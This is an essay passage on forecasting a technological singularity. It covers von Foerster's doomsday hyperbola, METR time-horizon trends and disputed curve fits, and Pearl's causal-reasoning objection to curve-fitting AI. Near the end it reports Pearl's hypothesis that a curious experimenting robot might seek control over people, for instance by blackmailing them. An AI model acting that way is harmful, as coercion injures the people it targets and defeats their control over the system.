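Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the price halves ten times, total spending on computing stays the same with an elasticity of 1, rises 32-fold with 1.5, and falls to 1/32 of its original level with 0.5. Only a value very close to 1 keeps the economy growing at its familiar rate, which economists call a knife-edge. Quiggin suggested that the value might be near 1 because in many problems, such as weather forecasting, each further step of improvement may need several times as much computation as the last.

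JW Mason, commenting on the 2012 repost, suspected that the measured elasticity was close to 1 only because of how statisticians count computers. If they count a machine as two when its speed doubles, the price per machine falls and the quantity rises regardless of what buyers want. Between 2001 and 2011, the dollar value of America's stock of computers rose by 3%, while the official index of their quantity rose by 133%. Mason took this as a sign that computing was becoming nearly free and that no singularity would follow.

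An argument about spending can show whether AI will take over the economy, but not whether machines will surpass people or improve their own design. Quiggin's latest conclusion is milder than his joke about fusion. When he reposted the review at the end of November, Quiggin (2026) described two possible futures in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. In one, superintelligent agents take over the economy. In the other, AI radically transforms fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves others much as they were, and investors in data centres lose most of their money. He found the second "a bit more plausible" and added that no one can tell for sure.

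### The day the population was due to become infinite

Dating the singularity from a hardware trend requires someone to choose the level that counts as the singularity, whereas a hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at a specific date. The best-documented hyperbolic forecast is about human population rather than machines, and its date passed in November 2026.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. Newspapers and magazines around the world discussed it, as the historian Alan MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, recounts. The three began from a difference between people and other animals. As a population of animals grows, its members compete for food and growth slows. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a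 larger population might be better at dealing with nature, live better and grow faster. If the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to N^(1/q), where N is the population, then

dN/dt = aN^(1+1/q)

This is the power-law equation for a mathematical singularity, with r equal to 1 + 1/q. Its solution is a hyperbola:

N = K/(t* − t)^q

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of the world's population, going back to the time of Christ, and used least squares to find the K, q and t* that fitted best. They got

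N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical miss was about 7%, which is very good for data covering nearly 2,000 years. An exponent q of 0.99 gives an r of 2.01, so each doubling of the population roughly quadrupled the number of people added per year. The standard error was 0.009 for q and 5.5 years for the date.

The choice of 13 November was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Alice Gibbs (2026) for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but the calculation only placed the date between mid-2021 and mid-2032.

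On this curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before the predicted date. According to Amanda Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026), the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and the formula implied doublings every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion, and 5.5 billion for 1993, which is also close. But it gives 11 billion for 2010, 27 billion for 2020, and more than 200 billion for the start of 2026, when the real population was a little over 8 billion.

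MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. Its central assumption, that growth would keep speeding up, had failed much earlier, because the growth rate peaked in the 1960s, soon after the paper came out. The formula required growth of about 1.5% a year in 1960, rising to 2.9% by 1993. Actual growth ran slightly above 2% in the 1960s and then fell. The early surplus offset the later shortfall, so anyone who checked only the size of the population would have found the formula accurate for about 30 years after the growth rate began to fall.

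A change in behaviour stopped the growth. Cohen observed that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Shendruk notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The paper's closing pages had themselves called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and estimated that this would mean cutting the birth rate to about half. Luis Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster was being tongue-in-cheek, and that he wanted to show how badly past data predict a system that can regulate itself and to persuade people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

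The standard error of 5.5 years measured how closely the 24 estimates fixed the date, assuming growth kept following the formula. It did not include the chance that growth would depart from the formula, which could not have been calculated from any amount of earlier data. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The forecast was wrong despite this increasing precision. Run backwards, the formula gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so von Foerster's team already knew that it held only for a limited period.

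### A Tuesday in 2034

Cam Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, applied a hyperbola to AI, half in jest and with a countdown clock. He took five measures:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models;
- the number of tokens a dollar buys;
- the time between releases of leading models;
- the share of code that AI writes;
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI over the previous twelve months.

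To each he fitted the curve x = k/(t* − t) + c.

Pedersen noticed that this procedure can produce a date even when the data contain no real curvature. When t* is very far away, the hyperbola is almost a straight line, and a straight line fits a lot of noisy data quite well. Without real curvature, the fit keeps improving as t* moves into the future, so the "date" is just the last year in the search range. He therefore accepted a date only if the fit was best at some particular t* and got worse on either side.

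Of the five measures, only the count of papers passed, and its best date was 18 July 2034. Removing that count moved the date to the edge of the search range, and removing any other measure left the date unchanged. Pedersen later corrected three mistakes a reader had found in the exam scores and got the same date to the millisecond, because the scores had no influence on it. He concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate and that human excitement about them was accelerating.

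Pedersen's test for a date is sensible, but his data can't support the claim about a constant rate. An exam score cannot rise above 100%, so it could never have gone to infinity, however capable the models became. He also fitted the logarithm of tokens per dollar, which turns exponential growth into a straight line, so a straight line there means that computing got cheaper quickly, by a constant percentage. The share of code had only two data points, and a curve with two adjustable numbers always fits two points exactly.

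### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is a better candidate for curve fitting, because it has no built-in maximum and covers models since 2019. To measure it, METR first had people do a set of tasks, mostly in software. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success. An attempt counted as a failure if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. Models then attempt the same tasks with no time limit.

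For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. If a model had an eight-hour horizon and its odds of success halved each time the task doubled in length, it would succeed half the time on eight-hour tasks, 80% of the time on two-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 32-hour tasks. The horizon therefore measures difficulty. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours, or that anybody could rely on it for an eight-hour job.

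| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | spring 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The figures come from successive versions of the test, so small differences between them mean little. In the years to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. By November 2026, it was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Hamza Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which took that figure and the latest horizon from The Information.

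METR's time-horizon estimates have become less precise as models have improved. In January METR increased its number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), but a month later its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the larger set nearly saturated. With so few long tasks, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the rest of its title says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

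The trend is more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error has little effect on a predicted date. If the horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, in mid-2028. If today's horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, that date moves by only about four months, whereas going back to a doubling time of seven months moves it to 2030.

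It is less clear what would happen on that date. William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models improving steadily would appear to speed up while their time horizons were in the two-to-30-minute range.

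Most of the tasks also have answers that a program can check. METR later added tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful (summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a one-year horizon on checkable software tasks might still choose research projects badly.

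### The hyperbola that an exponential beat

In 2025 a contributor to the internet forum LessWrong fitted hyperbolas to METR's data, which then covered models up to GPT-5. The contributor used von Foerster's formula, with the time horizon in place of the population, and had to choose the exponent q by hand. Each choice gave a different date on which the horizon would become infinite.

| q | Equivalent r | Date of infinite horizon |
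|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 11 December 2027 |

The contributor thought even an exponent of 3 was hard to justify, partly because the corresponding exponents in physics are usually around 1. By that standard, every acceptable date has passed. The last fell two days after von Foerster's doomsday, and the horizon is now about a week. Like Ord, the contributor did not equate an infinite horizon with a technological singularity.

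The hyperbola had looked convincing because its squared error was several times smaller than that of an exponential. Another user found that the code had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves, so the long horizons of recent models had the most influence. It had fitted the exponential to their logarithms, where a factor-of-two miss counts the same for two seconds as for two hours. The code then scored both curves on the horizons themselves, which put the exponential at a disadvantage. When the second user fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential's error fell from 1.29 to 0.107, about half the 0.209 of the hyperbola with q equal to 2. The exponential also fit better when both curves used logarithms. The original contributor agreed and corrected the post.

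There had been a clue in the first set of fits, where the hyperbola's error kept shrinking as q increased, up to 40. Since r is 1 + 1/q, a q of 40 means an r of 1.025, which makes the curve nearly exponential.

The exponential's success in fitting past data doesn't settle what comes next. The second user also tried a curve whose exponent grows exponentially, which was hard to tell from the plain exponential by eye. An S-shaped curve, which has an extra adjustable number, fitted slightly better than either. The three curves nearly coincided over the past data but gave very different predictions for the future.

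### Guesses, surveys and a scenario

Other dates come from people's judgement. Good guessed 1978, which was wrong, as was his better-known statement in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear in the twentieth century. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. A missed date is evidence against the method that produced it, so Good's misses are a good reason to distrust guesses based on cost and difficulty. His argument for an intelligence explosion didn't depend on the date, so the misses don't affect it.

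Some critics suspect that predicted dates reflect wishful thinking. In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly proposed the Maes-Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to this law, people tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) and did not find the pattern. More than a third of the predictions were for 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when people made them, and experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts.

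Large surveys average out individual hopes, but their results depend on how the questions are worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, compared with 2060 in the same survey a year earlier. For automating every occupation, the 2023 forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. Neither date is a forecast of an intelligence explosion, and the 69-year gap between them mostly reflects the wording, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job.

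In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, AI automates coding, then AI research, and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027. By April 2026 the team had moved its date to mid-2028 or later because progress had been slower than expected, according to John Clark's mailing-list post *Human extinction outlook* (2026). Seven months later, however, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that a measured speed-up of research at Anthropic was several months ahead of the original scenario.

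The scenario's forecasting model also drew criticism. One version assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), objected that such a curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of the data. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings take 40 months, whatever the starting horizon. If fully automated coding requires a horizon about a thousand times today's, or ten doublings, the curve gets there in 26 months. If today's models were a thousand times worse and needed 20 doublings, it would get there in 35 months. With a constant doubling time of four months, the two waits would be 40 and 80 months. The forecast was therefore short mostly because the model assumed that doubling times shrink, and the measured horizons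 offered little evidence for that at the time.

Forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she thought this was much too conservative, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By November the best models had a time horizon of about 40 hours.

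Cotra's miss is a reason to shift forecasts of time horizons earlier. It is a weaker reason to believe a predicted date for the singularity, because she was forecasting a test result less than a year ahead. The miss doesn't show whether each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

### Does every curve bend?

A common objection to extrapolating these trends is that exponential growth always turns into an S-curve, or sigmoid, which starts like an exponential, then slows and levels off under some limit. This is true of physical quantities, and von Foerster's population is a striking case. But knowing that there is a limit isn't enough to locate it, and early data rarely help. The standard S-curve, the logistic, falls below a pure exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the limit already reached, so it is 10% below at 10% of the limit and 50% below at half the limit. A single measurement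 that could be off by a factor of two, as time horizons often are, wouldn't reveal the slowdown until growth was halfway to the limit.

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) collects cases in which forecasters predicted too early that a trend would slow. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon level off, but they kept falling. Official energy forecasts predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would flatten, but it continued at the same rate. Early in 2026, a team at the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released was well above the team's curve.

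Alexander advises studying the process behind a trend or, if that isn't possible, using Lindy's law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which gives it another seven years. Under the distribution he assumes, a trend of age a has an a/(a + s) chance of lasting s more years. A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 7/9 chance of lasting two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner. He argues that anyone who says AI will stop short of some alarming level should either model the process or explain why they reject Lindy's law.

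He is right that "all exponentials bend" is not a forecast unless it comes with a ceiling or a time. But his own number depends heavily on when the trend is taken to have begun. If it began in 2024, when time horizons started doubling about every four months, his method gives a 50% chance that this pace ends within two years. He also selected cases in which people predicted an S-curve too early. Lindy's law would have done badly on population growth. By 1960 the hyperbola had fitted for nearly 2,000 years, so the law would have put the chance of a break within ten years at about 0.5%, yet the break came within that decade.

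One failure can't refute a rule about probabilities, but it supports Alexander's first piece of advice. People who knew that families had already become smaller in richer countries had a reason to expect the bend, and nobody could have found that reason in the 24 population totals. For AI, the equivalent is knowledge of chips, data centres, money and research methods. Alexander reports that forecasters who follow these closely expect developers to keep scaling up at the current rate for a few more years. They are less sure whether progress could then speed up further, because that depends on how much AI contributes to its own improvement.

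## Can a system that fits data reason about cause and effect?

The best-known version of the curve-fitting objection is Judea Pearl's. He argues that fitting any amount of data cannot show what an action would do. An AI system would have to judge this to improve its successor. Pearl won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for working out in the 1980s how machines could reason efficiently with probabilities. After that work, he decided that reasoning about cause and effect required more than probabilities.

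In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl said that deep learning's impressive achievements "amount to just fitting a curve to data". He also said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems. His complaint was about the kind of question such systems could answer.

### The ladder of causation

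Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest level, association, includes questions such as how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to also buy floss. The answer is a conditional probability, P(y | x), which a shop can calculate from its receipts.

The middle level is intervention, or what an action would do, such as what would happen to sales if the shop doubled its price. Old receipts may be misleading because earlier price rises happened under market conditions that might not hold now. Pearl writes the answer as P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that somebody sets x to a value instead of observing it.

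Counterfactuals are at the top. They are questions about how a case whose outcome we know would have turned out if something had been different. For example, Joe left college after two years, and we know his salary. What would he earn if he had finished?

Pearl argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that a question on one level can be answered only with information from that level or a higher one. In his view, a system that optimises some property of the observed data, and refers to nothing outside them, stays on the lowest level whatever the goal of its training. He was answering researchers who had said that deep learning differs from curve fitting because its training is meant to avoid fitting the data too closely. If he is right, the limit applies to a network of any size, trained on any amount of passively collected data.

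### Two answers from one table

A well-known medical example shows the difficulty. In 1986, C. R. Charig and colleagues published figures in the *British Medical Journal* on treatments for kidney stones, including open surgery (A) and removal through a small puncture (B). The table shows how often each succeeded.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
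| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B on both small and large kidney stones. B still did better overall because A was used for most of the large stones, which are harder to treat.

Suppose that doctors looked at the size of the stone and then chose the treatment. The overall rates are then an unfair comparison, and Pearl's adjustment formula corrects it:

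P(success | do(A)) = P(success | A, small) × P(small) + P(success | A, large) × P(large)

Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones, so the shares are 0.51 and 0.49. If everyone got A, the expected success rate would be 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49, or 83%. The same calculation for B gives 78%. Adjusting for stone size reverses the order, so A is the better treatment.

Suppose instead that the same numbers came from a process in which doctors assigned treatments without regard to stone size and measured the stones some time later. Size would then be partly a result of the treatment, with 75% of A's patients left with large stones but only 23% of B's. Adjusting for size would be a mistake, because it would hide one of the ways B helps. The overall rates would be the right comparison, and B would be better.

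A network trained on these records could learn every percentage in the table and still be unable to determine which treatment to recommend. Adding a million times as many patients in the same proportions wouldn't help. The right recommendation depends on whether size came before the choice of treatment. Even if it did, the adjustment is correct only if nothing else influenced both the choice and the outcome, and Pearl notes that this assumption cannot be tested with data of this kind.

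### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) formalized Pearl's claim and proved it as a theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They describe a system by a structural causal model, which contains the variables people can observe, the background factors they can't, a rule that computes each observed variable from its causes, and the probabilities of the background factors. An intervention replaces one rule with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Someone who had the complete model could answer questions on all three levels, but people usually have only the data it generates.

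One of their examples works with very simple data. Half of the patients in a hospital get a treatment, and half of each group survive. Perhaps the treatment does nothing. But the hospital might instead have four equally common kinds of patient:

- patients who get the treatment and survive, and would have survived without it;
- patients who get the treatment and die, and would have died without it;
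- patients who don't get it and survive, and would also have survived with it;
- patients who don't get it and die, although it would have saved them.

The records would look the same. But treating everyone would leave the survival rate at 50% if the treatment does nothing, and raise it to 75% if the hospital has these four kinds of patient.

Observational data can also hide the harm an intervention would do. In another of their examples, survival is 43 percentage points higher among patients who took a drug than among those who didn't, but giving the drug to everyone would cut survival from 40% to 25%. The drug looked beneficial because the doctors had been good at picking the patients it would help.

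A randomised trial, which assigns treatments by chance, would reveal the truth in both cases, but a trial can't always show what a treatment did to a particular patient. Suppose half of the treated patients survive, and so do half of the untreated patients. The treatment may have no effect on anyone, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. If a patient took it and died, the first explanation implies that she would have died anyway, and the second implies that she would have lived without it.

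The causal hierarchy theorem generalises these examples. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one if the lower-level facts about a system determine all of its higher-level facts. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero, so a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. The level of doing never collapses to the level of seeing. As *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states, the observed probabilities never determine the effects of all interventions without added assumptions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for models that describe a system in coarser terms, so a network can't avoid the limit by forming more general concepts.

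The theorem rules out a method that takes only lower-level facts, makes no assumptions, and reliably answers every higher-level question. More computing power doesn't help, because even perfect knowledge of the lower-level probabilities is compatible with several models that imply different answers to the higher-level questions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against treating the theorem as a general impossibility result for causal inference. Many causal questions can be answered by combining observations with partial knowledge of what causes what, and under fairly mild assumptions observations can reveal some of the causes.

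The theorem concerns the information a reasoner receives, not how the reasoner works, so it limits a human statistician who has only the kidney-stone table as much as a neural network with the same data. The objection to machine learning therefore needs a further premise, that the training data contain nothing from the upper two levels.

### Causal knowledge from text

That premise fails when the data are text, as Pearl accepted in an interview with his co-author (Mackenzie, 2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*). He said that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore" because text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals, a possibility he had not allowed for in his earlier argument.

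Pearl tested ChatGPT on a problem from his book. A captain gives a signal, two riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. The problem is to work out whether the prisoner would have lived if one rifleman had held his fire. ChatGPT first digressed about the dangers of shooting people. After some prompting, it explained that the other rifleman's shot would have killed him anyway, an answer Pearl graded A+. He still thought ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He expected that anyone who gave it a problem with the same structure about inoculations would have to prompt it from scratch.

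He took a similar position in a 2026 interview, The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner*. He said that language models do not break the rules of the ladder, because they work from articles by doctors who have already interpreted records of smokers and non-smokers, rather than from the raw records.

The kidney-stone table shows how much this concession allows. A model that has read that surgeons measure a stone before choosing an operation has the fact that the table lacks. It can then pick the right diagram, apply the adjustment formula and recommend A, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Pearl's own method also needs assumptions from outside the data. He said in the interview that people can assert that the sun doesn't respond to the rooster without running an experiment, so long as they are willing to defend the assumption. Like most people, the model takes its assumptions from others,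 including their mistaken ones.

A system that answers causal questions correctly might still be repeating stored answers instead of working them out. Pearl used to think that faking causal reasoning was practically impossible, because the number of possible questions grows so fast with the number of variables that no machine could store all the answers. He now adds that a language model can get around this limit by taking answers from the internet. A fair test therefore needs questions whose answers aren't already on the internet.

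Hanna Dettki and colleagues ran one such test in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?* (2025). They described systems in which two causes share one effect, and asked people and four language models how likely one event was, given the others. The better models' answers were often closer to the correct pattern than people's. This is some evidence against Pearl's view that a model has to start again with every new problem. But the systems had only three variables, and the questions stated what caused what, so the test measured how well the models reason from a given causal model, not whether they can discover one.

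### Learning by acting

A machine can also get causal information by acting. If a system could assign the two kidney-stone treatments at random, stone size would no longer influence the choice, and the plain success rates would measure the effects of the treatments. If doctors had originally chosen the treatment by stone size, A would succeed in about 83% of cases and B in 78%. If stone size had been a result of the treatment, these rates would be reversed. With 350 patients in each group, the trial would point to the correct explanation about 95% of the time.

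The system could analyse this trial by fitting the same formula, with the same least-squares method, that it would use on the original records. The fitted numbers would then estimate the effect of an intervention, because the data came from a trial. So a machine stays on the lowest level because it has only passive data and no causal assumptions, not because it works by adjusting numbers to match data.

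Reinforcement learning supplies this kind of active data. Bareinboim and colleagues list it as the form of machine learning that belongs to the level of intervention. Pearl ranked it slightly lower in 2023, at "level one and three-fourths". A program that has played many games of chess can learn that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. In his view, it can't infer anything from this about a third move that it hasn't tried, or predict the effect of taking two actions together when it has only tried them separately.

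This is true of a program that keeps a separate score for every move, but too strong for one that uses a neural network. A network gives similar positions similar scores, so it routinely rates moves it has never tried. Those ratings are not guaranteed to be right. For example, two drugs that are each safe may be dangerous together, and a system that has tested them only one at a time needs some knowledge of how they work to predict the danger.

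In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind studied what an agent must have learned if it copes well with change. Their agent makes decisions in an environment where someone may intervene on any of the variables, and it is told about each intervention. They proved that, for almost all such environments, an agent that chooses optimally under a large enough set of interventions must have learned the causal model of everything that affects its success. A nearly optimal agent must have learned an approximate model, which is more accurate the smaller the agent's losses are.

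The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices, much as one can learn a gambler's beliefs from the bets she accepts. For example, suppose an agent bets on whether kidney patients will recover, and a hospital that used to choose treatments by stone size announces that everyone will now get A. An agent that had learned only the overall success rates would put the chance of recovery at 78% and refuse a bet worth taking only if the chance is above 80%. The true chance is 83%, so it should have accepted. If an agent chooses correctly at all odds and after every announcement of this kind, its choices reveal the probability it assigns to each outcome under each intervention. Those probabilities are enough to reconstruct what causes what.

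Sceptics therefore can't conclude that a system lacks a causal model just because it was fitted to data. A fitted system without a causal model must fail under some changes to its environment, so one that copes with those changes must have learned a causal model. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given system copes. The theorem does not show that training will produce a robust agent, and it covers only decisions that don't themselves alter the variables that matter, which leaves out much of ordinary life. It is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because an agent that knows the effects of interventions must have learned them from experiments, from text or from assumptions built into its design.

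Pearl illustrates learning by acting with a baby in a crib who plays with toys until she knows that the green ones make a noise and the yellow ones don't. Psychologists study this kind of learning with the "blicket" test, in which a machine lights up when certain objects are placed on it. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models versions of the test in which they could choose which objects to try. The models reliably found the rule when any one of the special objects was enough to switch on the machine, but struggled when it took two together, even when the evidence was just as good. Adults tend to make the same mistake, which suggests that the models picked it up from human writing. Having a model list possible rules and reject those the evidence contradicted reduced the error considerably.

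The failure is real and resembles Pearl's complaint about combined actions. But it shrinks when the model follows a better procedure, so it is not a limit on what fitted systems can do. The models in both 2025 tests are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

### A machine scientist

Pearl has set a harder test. In 2018 he asked whether a robot scientist could plan an experiment and find new answers to open scientific questions. In 2026 he proposed a stricter version, in which the machine gets raw data about patients, smoking and cancer and can run some experiments, but must find out what it can without articles from the internet. He thought no current language model could do it.

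Recent work in chemistry and biology meets some of these conditions. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving Claude Opus 5 a laboratory's raw measurements of chemical compounds and a two-sentence prompt. In about 20 minutes, the model produced an analysis that matched the laboratory's own, with a purity of 96.4% compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The data were raw, but the question of what the samples contained is at the level of association.

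Designing a protein comes closer to intervention, because it requires predicting how a molecule will behave once someone makes it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside firms made and tested proteins that Claude had designed to bind to chosen targets. Some of the strongest bound several times more tightly than the best published result. No article could have settled the outcome of these tests in advance. But Claude had learned its biochemistry from human writing, which Pearl's conditions rule out.

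The case most like a discovery from raw data is also the most disputed. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had found the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes, and its hallmark is repeated stretches of DNA. The researchers set about 950 AI agents to search a huge DNA database (Bassi, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, 2026) for systems built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*, 2026). The agents identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20 for further study (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system*, 2026).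 One agent noticed the repeats just by looking at the sequence (Constantin, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, 2026).

Within days, an expert at the University of Copenhagen questioned how independent the discovery had been. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The discovery was still causing controversy in October (Hunt, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

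The dispute is about who deserves credit and how much the agents did alone. It matters less for Pearl's challenge, because the search would not have met that challenge even if Anthropic's account is right. The reported finding, that certain repeats lie next to a certain enzyme, is an association. Learning what the system does requires changing or removing parts of it and seeing what happens, and nobody knew the system's function when Anthropic made its announcement. The agents also recognised the repeats as interesting because biologists had already written a great deal about CRISPR.

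Nobody has yet shown that a language model can pass Pearl's test under all its conditions. The ban on articles is a good way to find out where a model's causal knowledge comes from, but a poor way to measure what the model can achieve. Human scientists would also do badly if they had to start without any literature, and an AI system working on its successor would have all of it. An intelligence explosion depends on whether the system can answer causal questions that nobody has answered before, with whatever help it can get from books and experiments.

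### What is left of the objection

Pearl does not think that machines will stay on the lower levels. He told The Peterman Pod that he didn't expect language models alone to reach general intelligence, but he saw no impediment to reaching it by combining them with the mathematics of interventions and counterfactuals. When the interviewer proposed a fleet of robots that would repeatedly run experiments and feed the results to a language model, Pearl agreed that this could supply some of what was missing. In 2023 he had described how a machine that chose its own experiments and revised its own theories could become smarter than scientists. He rejects the conclusion of people who cite his remark about curve fitting as a reason to dismiss superhuman AI.

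Pearl regards the experimenting robot as dangerous. He thinks babies explore because they crave control over their surroundings, and that a robot with the same craving would want to control people too, since they are part of its surroundings. It might, for example, blackmail them with what it knew about them. But the link between curiosity and control is only Pearl's hypothesis, and a machine may not need such a drive to do science. The agents in the enzyme search, for instance, looked through the database because people told them to.

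Once a system can experiment, the objection is mostly about how many experiments it needs and how long they take. A trial of whether a habit causes cancer may take decades because tumours grow slowly, however fast the experimenter thinks. There are also too many possible experiments to run them all. Twenty changes that a designer could make or leave out allow more than a million combinations, and predicting the untested ones takes assumptions about how the changes interact. A system with a good causal model needs fewer trials than one without, so causal inference, Pearl's subject, matters for the speed of progress even where it sets no absolute limit.

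Experiments are unusually easy to run in research on AI itself. An agent can run a controlled experiment by changing one line of a training program and comparing the results of the two versions. It can also answer some counterfactual questions. If it has saved the starting weights and the random numbers, it can repeat a training run with a single difference and see what would have happened, whereas a doctor can't go back and give a patient the other treatment. The runs still take computing power and time, and a small model may respond to a change differently from a large one. Applying a small model's result to a large one therefore requires an assumption that only a larger experiment can check.

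## Can a fitted model go beyond its training data?

The second form of the curve-fitting objection is that a system might be unable to discover anything new even if it reasons well about causes. The argument is that a fitted curve is reliable only near its data, so a model trained on human writing can recombine what people know but can't make the discoveries that an intelligence explosion would need.

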